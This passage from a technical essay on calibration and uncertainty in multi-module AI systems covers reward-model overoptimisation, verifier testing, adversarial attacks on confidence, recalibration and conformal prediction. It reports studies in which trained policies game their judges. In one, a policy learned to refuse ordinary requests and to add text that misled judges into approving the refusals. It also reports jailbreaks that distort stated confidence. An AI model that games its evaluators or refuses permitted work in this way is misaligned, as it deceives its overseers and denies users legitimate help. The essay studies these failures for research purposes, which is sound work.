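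Errors in the score affect the quality of the chosen answer only if they change the ranking. The arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry rewards therefore doesn't affect which answer best-of-n chooses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about constant errors in general.

### Training against a reward model

Best-of-n chooses among answers that a model would have written anyway. Reinforcement learning changes the model, known as the policy, so that high-scoring outputs become common. Those outputs can include kinds that the reward model's developers never tested.

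Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the usual result in 2022, using a learned "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality. The score used in training kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between the two scores grew predictably with the amount of optimisation, and that retraining on new human feedback slowed the growth but helped less each time.

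More recent work finds the same pattern with generative reward models, which are language models that write a judgement instead of outputting a bare number. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write short stories and rated them on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 of winning a comparison. Between steps 320 and 460 of one run, the policy's rating by the judge that trained it rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating by a larger reference model fell from 803 to 502. The two scales are separate, but the 301-point fall on the second implies that the reference model would pick the earlier policy's story about 85% of the time.

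Tests on fixed data did not predict which judges would train good policies. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the reference model more often on pairs of human-written stories, but judges that answered directly produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight settings. One reasoning judge trained a better policy when its accuracy was 79.2% than after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

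These results depend on the reference model, which was trained on Reddit votes and answers directly, so its ratings may favour similar judges. A different judge preferred the stories from the direct-answer setup in only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, 94% of the highest-rated policy's stories began with the same line, which suggests that even the reference rating was a poor measure of writing quality.

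In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw a similar split when a judge marked answers against written criteria. On difficult medical questions, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell to about 28%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. A fixed bias in either judge can't explain why one score fell as the other rose, because it would shift that judge's whole curve up or down without changing its shape. But the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the policy did.

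### A case where the truth is known

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The program had only 124,416 possible inputs, so they could compute exactly which features had decided each case and give every explanation a true score without needing a trusted judge.

One flawed verifier rewarded explanations for citing enough features to settle the decision, but did not penalise them for citing irrelevant features. The policy learned to cite nearly every feature, and in one case it cited eight when three had decided the outcome. The verifier's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.871 on average. Verifiers whose errors left the ranking nearly intact did no harm.

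The researchers could anticipate such problems by testing the verifiers before any training. They wrote explanations with known faults and measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The verifier that ignored irrelevant features did so 21% of the time, while one that checked only whether the explanation named the right decision did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. The second verifier soon gave every output the maximum score, so the policy learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps. The tests predicted the kind of failure, but the amount of damage varied between repeated experiments.

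This suggests that a useful certificate would include a test, before training, of whether the reward model correctly ranks outputs containing faults that the policy could learn. Calibration on the original model's outputs is weak evidence of calibration on the outputs that training will make common, so the developer should repeat the test on the policy's own outputs as training continues. The developer should also monitor specific faults as well as overall success. In *CriticHack* (2026), training robots on a visual reward could make them succeed more often and also handle the wrong object more often.

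### When the trusted measure fails too

A stronger judge can reveal inflated scores only if the policy has not learned to mislead it too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with small judges and checked them with a much larger one, gpt-oss-120b. When the small judges did not reason, most policies reached the top training score of 9, but the large judge's scores eventually fell, as in earlier studies.

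Both scores rose with small judges that had learned to imitate the large judge's reasoning. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that one policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that misled judges into approving the refusal. The large judge still failed to detect this after the researchers rewrote its instructions to describe the pattern. On a public creative writing benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same policy scored 89.6%, above several much stronger models.

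Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence if both can miss the same errors. A certificate based on a second model's verdicts needs some checks by people or by a program that can compute the right answer.

### Deliberate attacks on confidence

An attacker can deliberately search for weaknesses like those that training exposed by accident, and may target the confidence score instead of the answer. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) studies altered inputs that change a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted label. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows that such attacks can raise or lower confidence.

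Suppose an image classifier labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly. The system accepts the 900 labels with high confidence, 10 of which are wrong. It sends the other 100 images to a person, who corrects the 40 wrong labels among them. If an attacker raises the confidence of those 40 labels, the classifier's accuracy is still 95%, but the system now accepts 50 wrong labels. If the attacker lowers every score, all 1,000 images go to the person, who may be unable to keep up.

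Measuring accuracy would reveal neither attack. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* finds that defences designed to protect labels preserve accuracy but don't protect calibration well enough.

Attacks can also seriously distort the confidence that language models state. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found this with both altered inputs and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's training. The attacks could also affect the models' answers. Most of the defences tested were ineffective or made the problem worse. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently.

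An ordinary calibration certificate does not protect against this, because it describes average calibration on unaltered inputs. A detector with an expected calibration error of 0 on those inputs could still give a score of 0.99 to every wrong answer an attacker selects. A certificate that covers attacks would have to guarantee a limit on how much calibration can worsen when inputs change by up to a stated amount, and it would not apply to larger changes.

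## Which repairs work, and what does each leave unmended?

Engineers can change the score, the decision that uses it, the form of the output, or the connections between modules. Most start with the score because they can correct it without retraining the detector or changing the planner.

### Refitting the score

Recalibration needs held-out data because a model does better on cases it has already seen. scikit-learn warns that a function fitted on training data would therefore put scores too close to 0 and 1. Its guide covers three functions. With z as a score's logit and σ as the sigmoid function, they are:

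- Platt scaling: new score = σ(a × z + b)
- temperature scaling: new score = σ(z / T), or the softmax of the logits divided by T if there are several classes
- isotonic regression: the step function that never falls as the score rises and has the smallest total squared difference from the outcomes

The developer usually chooses a and b, or T, to minimise the log loss on the held-out data. The table shows the results of fitting each function to the ten invented detections used to introduce calibration. It lists five of the ten.

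| Original score | Pedestrian? | Platt | Temperature | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| 0.81 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0 |

Here a is about 0.46, b is −0.37 and T is 2.6. With the boxes in the same two groups of five as before, Platt scaling lowers the ECE from 0.20 to 0.08, and temperature scaling lowers it to 0.07. Isotonic regression seems to do better still, since each of its three values matches the frequency of pedestrians among the boxes that receive it. But it gives the two lowest-scoring boxes a 0 only because both happened to be empty. If a tenth of such boxes contained a pedestrian, two in a row would be empty 81% of the time. A planner that brakes at 2% would then fail to brake for any of the pedestrians in such boxes.

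According to scikit-learn's documentation, isotonic regression does at least as well as Platt scaling with more than about 1,000 cases, while Platt scaling suits smaller samples. For use in a planner, many of those cases must have scores near the planner's threshold. If 2% of boxes at some score contain pedestrians, an estimate of that rate has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points with 100 boxes and still 0.44 points with 1,000.

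The simpler functions need less data because they make stronger assumptions. Platt scaling is exactly right if the logits of pedestrians and of other objects both follow normal distributions with the same variance, because the log odds are then a linear function of z. Temperature scaling can't change a score of 0.5, whose logit is 0, so it can't correct for a change in the base rate. In the earlier example, moving from the hospital to the screening clinic divided the odds of disease by 11. Correcting for this means subtracting 2.4 from every logit, which Platt scaling can do with its constant b.

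The labels determine which event the new score refers to. If a developer labels each box by whether a person was in the car's path two seconds later, the fitted function estimates the chance of that event instead of the chance that the box contains a pedestrian. If the original score is only weakly related to where people will walk, the new scores will all be close to the base rate. As with the large and small boxes earlier, none of the three functions can give different new scores to two boxes with the same original score.

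### When conditions change after the fit

A recalibration function reflects only the conditions in the developer's data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite image classifiers using a temperature fitted on clear images. Under medium simulated cloud, one group of models had an ECE of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. In heavier cloud, temperature scaling raised the ECE but still improved the log loss, so whether it helped depended on the measure.

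Hekler and colleagues found that recalibration can leave a model worse calibrated under severe shift than it would be without it. A likely reason is that the newer models they tested were underconfident on ordinary photographs. Recalibration raised those models' scores, which were then too high when the shift lowered their accuracy.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of remedies, covering 420 models and eight tasks with real shifts, such as X-rays from a different scanner. The best remedy for a single model was to add unrelated images to the calibration set, in this case photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary calibration images. With this addition, plain temperature scaling did at least as well under shift as a method designed for shift.

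The texture photographs presumably help by lowering the model's confidence in anything unfamiliar. On several tasks, adding them made calibration worse on unshifted images. Lowering confidence would also be the wrong correction for the fog images described earlier, where the estimated probabilities were already too low. When Roschewitz and colleagues averaged the outputs of three models, adding textures often did harm, and applying ordinary temperature scaling to each model before averaging worked best. They also found that models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were better calibrated under shift, regardless of the recalibration method.

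If a developer knows how conditions will change, reweighting the calibration data can help. In an earlier example, a score of 0.3 meant a 20% chance of a pedestrian by day and 70% by night, and a fifth of the boxes came from night driving. If half of them will come from night driving in future, the developer can give the night boxes more weight, so that a score of 0.3 maps to a probability of 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 70% = 45%.

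*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which concerns language models that judge answers, states the two assumptions behind reweighting. Cases that look the same must have the same chance of being positive in both settings, and the calibration data must include every kind of case found in the new setting. Reweighting can't supply a figure for night driving if all the calibration data comes from daytime. According to the paper, a failed attempt at reweighting doesn't prove the first assumption false, since the estimated weights may be poor.

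### Predicting losses correctly

Full calibration becomes impractical when a model chooses among many classes. It requires each class to occur as often as predicted among all cases with the same list of predicted probabilities. Even with probabilities in steps of a tenth, seven classes allow 8,008 lists, and a developer would need enough cases of each.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, propose a weaker requirement called decision calibration. For a given set of decision problems, the average loss computed from the predicted probabilities must equal the average loss that actually occurs. Formally, for every loss function ℓ and decision rule δ in the set,

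average of ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p)) = average of ℓ(Y, δ(p)),

where p is the list of predicted probabilities, Y is the true class and Ŷ is a class drawn at random according to p.

Suppose a hospital counts an untreated cancer as a loss of 10 and a needless treatment as a loss of 1. Out of 1,000 patients, it treats 200, whose predicted chance of cancer averages 40%, and leaves 800 untreated, whose predicted chance averages 2%. It expects a total loss of 200 × 0.6 × 1 + 800 × 0.02 × 10 = 280. If the true rates are 30% and 4%, the actual total is 460.

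The repair subtracts 10 points from each treated patient's probability and adds 2 points to each untreated patient's. Some patients may then cross the treatment threshold, and other hospitals have different costs, so one correction is not enough. The algorithm therefore repeats these steps:

1. Find the decision problem whose actions divide the cases into groups with the largest total gap between predicted and actual frequencies.
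2. Shift the predictions in each group by that group's average gap.
3. Stop when no decision problem in the set produces a total gap larger than a chosen tolerance.

The algorithm takes a number of rounds at most proportional to K/ε², where K is the number of possible actions and ε is the tolerance. The data it needs grows polynomially with the number of actions and classes, whereas full calibration can require data that grows exponentially with the number of classes. Apart from sampling error, the algorithm never increases the squared error of the predictions.

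Zhao and colleagues tested the method on photographs of skin lesions in seven categories, with a classifier that was about 90% accurate. With the original probabilities, a hospital's actual loss was generally much greater than its predicted loss. After recalibration, the two almost matched. Across 500 random loss functions with three actions each, the method reduced the gap between predicted and actual loss more than an established multi-class method did, but it improved the decisions themselves only slightly. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, 40,000 images for recalibration and 10,000 for testing, the method still reduced the gap, but by less and with more overfitting.

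Decision calibration mainly lets a hospital estimate the expected loss from its decisions. This is valuable when outcomes become known only years later, or never. But like ordinary calibration, its guarantee holds on average over all patients, not for each individual.

### Building the costs into the score

Another approach deliberately biases the score towards the less harmful error. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* adapts Platt and temperature scaling by choosing the constants that minimise the harm from miscalibration instead of the log loss. It also introduces MetaCal, which trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data and sorts their estimates for each case. If underestimates are five times as harmful as overestimates and there are 60 classifiers, MetaCal takes the 50th estimate from the bottom. It then trains a final model to predict the selected estimates. MetaCal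 beat the two scaling methods on several datasets and gave the most stable results.

A score biased to reflect the costs of errors is dangerous if the receiver also allows for those costs. Suppose the 60 estimates for an object average 1.5%, which is also the true chance of a pedestrian, and the 50th lowest is 2.5%. The planner brakes above 2% because a missed pedestrian is 50 times as bad as a needless stop. If it receives 2.5%, it brakes at an expected loss of 0.985, although driving on would lose only 0.75, because the score and the threshold both include the higher cost of a miss. A cost-aware score therefore suits a person who reads a risk figure without applying a formula, but an interface should not call it a probability.

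Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, go further and argue that an uncertainty measure has no meaning apart from how the rest of the system uses it. They propose deriving the requirement on a module from the requirement on the whole system:

sum over error levels of P(bad outcome at that level) × P(that level) < permitted failure rate.

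Suppose a tracker fails 5% of the time when the detector's calibration error is small and 60% of the time when it is large. The overall failure rate stays below 10% only if the error is large for at most 9% of objects. If a better tracker fails only 20% of the time at large errors, that limit rises to 33%. A team can therefore reduce failures by improving either the detector or the tracker.

They applied this to a system that warns pilots of vehicles on a runway. A simple tracker multiplied the odds that an object exists by score / (1 − score). Under the rule Küppers derived, this is correct only if the detector is calibrated and half of its boxes are real. Two other trackers used recorded data to learn how much evidence a run of scores provides. All three got worse as the detector's calibration error rose, the simple tracker fastest.

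The test included only 12 landing scenarios, but the result makes sense because the two better trackers in effect recalibrate the scores themselves. This works well for a single receiver, but it has to be done separately for each one, as with tuning a threshold.

The same study includes a driving planner that used the number less as a probability than as a weight for balancing staying in the lane against reaching the goal and avoiding other vehicles. In most conditions, the planner drove best when the researchers set the number to around 0.5, because very high and very low values both upset the balance. Calibrating the number might therefore not have helped.

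### Sets of answers instead of one score

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, called the coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the standard procedure. Suppose a developer has nine labelled objects and wants the set to contain an object's true class at least 80% of the time.

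1. For each labelled object, subtract the score of its true class from 1. In this example, the sorted results are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.90.
2. Take the result at rank (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of labelled objects and α is the permitted share of failures. Here the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth result is 0.65.
3. For a new object, include every class that scores at least 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.

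If the new object's scores are 0.50 for lamp post, 0.38 for pedestrian, 0.08 for cyclist and 0.04 for car, the set is {lamp post, pedestrian}.

The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the new object comes from the same population as the other nine, its result is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10 among the ten. It is one of the lowest eight 80% of the time, and the set then contains the true class. The guarantee holds even if the scores are uncalibrated or make no sense. But as Angelopoulos and Bates point out, bad scores produce useless sets, because the sets must be large to reach the same coverage.

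Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 500 calibration cases. The minimum rises with the coverage target because the rank in step 2 can't exceed n. A 98% guarantee requires at least 49 cases and a 99.9% guarantee at least 999. With fewer, the set must include every class. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples, so coverage with a particular sample can be above or below the target. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the distribution of that coverage. With 500 cases and a target of 90%, its standard deviation is about 1.3 percentage points.

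More importantly, the guarantee is for average coverage across new cases. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) distinguishes marginal coverage, P(truth in set) = 1 − α, from conditional coverage, P(truth in set | input) = 1 − α for every input. If 90% of objects appear by day with 95% coverage and 10% appear at night with 45% coverage, marginal coverage is 90%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about the data. A developer can still calibrate separately for day and night, but needs enough labelled cases of each.

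### Acting on a set

A prediction set doesn't give the probability of each of its members, so a planner can't compute expected losses from it. Hullman and colleagues note that prediction sets therefore suit a cautious decision-maker better than one who minimises expected loss. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*. They show that sets contain all the information needed by someone who wants to guarantee a result with, say, 95% probability. If that person knows only the set and its marginal coverage, the best rule is to choose the action with the best worst case over the set.

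If the set is {lamp post, pedestrian}, the worst-case loss is 1 for braking and 50 for driving on, so the car brakes. If the set is {lamp post}, it drives on. But a cut-off of 0.35 would leave out a pedestrian with a calibrated score of 0.10, and the car would drive on even though the expected loss is 5 for driving on and 0.90 for braking. A planner that used the probability itself would brake.

Sets that take the losses into account reduce this problem. Kiyani and colleagues choose which classes to include according to what each action would gain or lose, and their method outperformed other conformal methods in tests on medical diagnosis and recommendations. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution that the coverage guarantee allows, so outcomes outside the set count too. With 80% coverage, the true class could be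 missing from up to a fifth of sets. If the missing class were a pedestrian in a full fifth of cases, always driving on would have an average loss of at least 0.2 × 50 = 10.

### Robots that ask and cars that share

An early use of conformal prediction with language model planners was to decide when a robot should ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter. A language model lists possible actions and gives each a probability, and conformal prediction selects a set of them. If the set contains one action, the robot performs it. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

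Later steps depend on earlier ones, so Ren and colleagues calibrate whole tasks instead of steps. They give each calibration task the lowest score that the correct action had at any step. If the correct actions scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the task scores 0.6, and any cut-off up to 0.6 keeps the correct action in the set at every step. The guarantee therefore applies to the whole task without assuming that the steps are independent. Their system needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

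The calibration used 400 tasks, and the guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution and that the person always chooses correctly. The guarantee doesn't apply separately to the tasks that the robot does alone. If the robot fails 10% of all tasks and does half of all tasks alone, its failure rate when working alone could be as high as 20%.

*UNCAP* (Bhatt, Siva and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal calibration to vehicles that exchange text messages about what they see. It chooses the cut-off that leaves only the top class in the prediction set, then looks up the error rate that this cut-off would have had on the calibration data. The usual procedure fixes the error rate first and then finds the set.

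The guarantee no longer holds, because the cut-off depends on the new object's own scores. Suppose a classifier gives "lamp post" 0.40 and twelve other classes 0.05 each. Only "lamp post" scores above 0.05, so UNCAP's cut-off would be 0.05. In the nine-object example, every true class scored above 0.05, so UNCAP would give full confidence to a label that may be right 40% of the time.

When two vehicles see the same object, UNCAP uses the higher of their confidences. The higher of two calibrated scores can be too high, as the earlier examples of selection showed. Average confidence in detections rose from 0.25 to 0.71 when vehicles communicated, but taking the higher value can never lower confidence, so the increase doesn't show that the detections became more accurate.

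In simulation, the system's driving score, which combines progress with avoiding infractions, was 80.3%, compared with 48.9% without communication and 52.4% when vehicles broadcast everything without combining their detections. But Bhatt and colleagues don't compare calibrated with raw scores, so the gain may come entirely from cars sharing information about objects that one of them couldn't see.

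### Limiting missed objects in each kind of weather

A set of classes is no help if the detector reports no box. In November 2026, Taylor and colleagues applied a related method, conformal risk control, to the share of objects missed. For each kind of weather, they choose the highest score threshold for which

(n × observed miss rate + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ permitted miss rate,

where n is the number of labelled images in that weather. With 128 foggy images and a permitted rate of 20%, the observed rate can be at most 19.4%. Unlike the ECE, this rate includes objects that the detector never finds.

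On one set of bad-weather images, using separate thresholds for fog, rain, sand and snow kept the miss rate on new images between 18.8% and 19.4% in each condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. With a single threshold for all four, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog.

The guarantee limits the expected share of objects missed in a new image from the same weather to 20%. The detector could find everything in four images and nothing in the fifth and still meet this limit on average. The guarantee counts missing a distant parked car the same as missing a child in the road, and it doesn't limit false alarms. The limit also can't go below the share of objects that the detector never finds. To apply the guarantee, the car must know which weather it is in, but the researchers' camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog.

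Holding the miss rate constant also doesn't necessarily give the best trade-off between misses and false alarms. Taylor and colleagues instead weighted each miss by the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid it. With that weight fixed, separate thresholds for each kind of weather gave a weighted total of errors 0.98 to 1.03 times that of a single threshold. Their system that applies this weight to estimated probabilities does not yet guarantee a limit on misses. They plan to add that guarantee by finding the lowest weight that meets the limit in each kind of weather, and using it whenever the user's own weight is lower. Any fine-tuning of the detector would invalidate all of these calibrations.

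### Changing what passes between modules

The remaining repairs change the connections between modules. A developer can calibrate the final quantity instead of each score, as with the robot tasks above and the maps whose temperature was set using finished maps. This accounts for dependence between modules without requiring the developer to measure it. But each calibration example must run through the whole system, so thousands of images may yield only a few dozen examples. The developer must also recalibrate when any module changes, and a bad result doesn't reveal which module caused it.

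Modules can instead pass on the correlations between their errors along with their separate uncertainties. In the obstacle simulation, 250 joint samples were usually enough to measure the correlation for two modules. But the number of correlations grows from 1 for two modules to 45 for ten. Designers can also assume the worst case, which requires no joint data and is easy to check but can cause needless stops, as it did in that simulation.

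In joint training, the developer connects the detector and planner and adjusts both to reduce the loss from the final action. Internal signals, including the detector's score, then need no agreed meaning, so no module can misuse them as probabilities. Deglurkar and colleagues mention work that uses this kind of end-to-end learning to produce prediction sets suited to a later decision.

Joint training leaves engineers unable to inspect the signal that the detector sends to the planner. Deglurkar and colleagues note that engineers divide systems into modules partly because modules are easier to interpret and design. A jointly trained detector might send 0.9 for an object with a 3% chance of being a pedestrian, because that makes the planner brake. Braking is right, but a second module that saves video of likely pedestrians would save this object by mistake. Training also fixes how bad each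 kind of error is assumed to be, unless the planner receives that information as an input. If a lorry close behind makes a needless stop five times as bad, a planner that computes its threshold from calibrated probabilities can adjust at once, while a jointly trained one may need retraining. Joint training doesn't protect against new conditions either.

Since each repair addresses only some of the failures, a system may need several of them.

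| Failure | Repairs that address it | What they leave unmended |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scale | Platt scaling, temperature scaling or isotonic regression; decision calibration for known kinds of decision; a receiver that learns what raw scores mean | Cases with the same score but different risks |
| Shift | Base-rate correction; reweighting; unrelated images in the calibration set; separate calibration or thresholds for each condition | Conditions with no labelled data, or that the system can't recognise |
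| Dependence | Calibrating the final quantity; passing joint uncertainties; assuming the worst case | The need to remeasure after a module changes; needless caution in the worst-case version |
| Selection | Recalibrating on selected outputs, with the same number of candidates; estimating each option's value from all the scores | Outputs that further training or an attacker makes common |
| Wrong event | Relabelling the calibration data for the event the receiver needs; joint training on the final loss | Scores that contain little information about that event |
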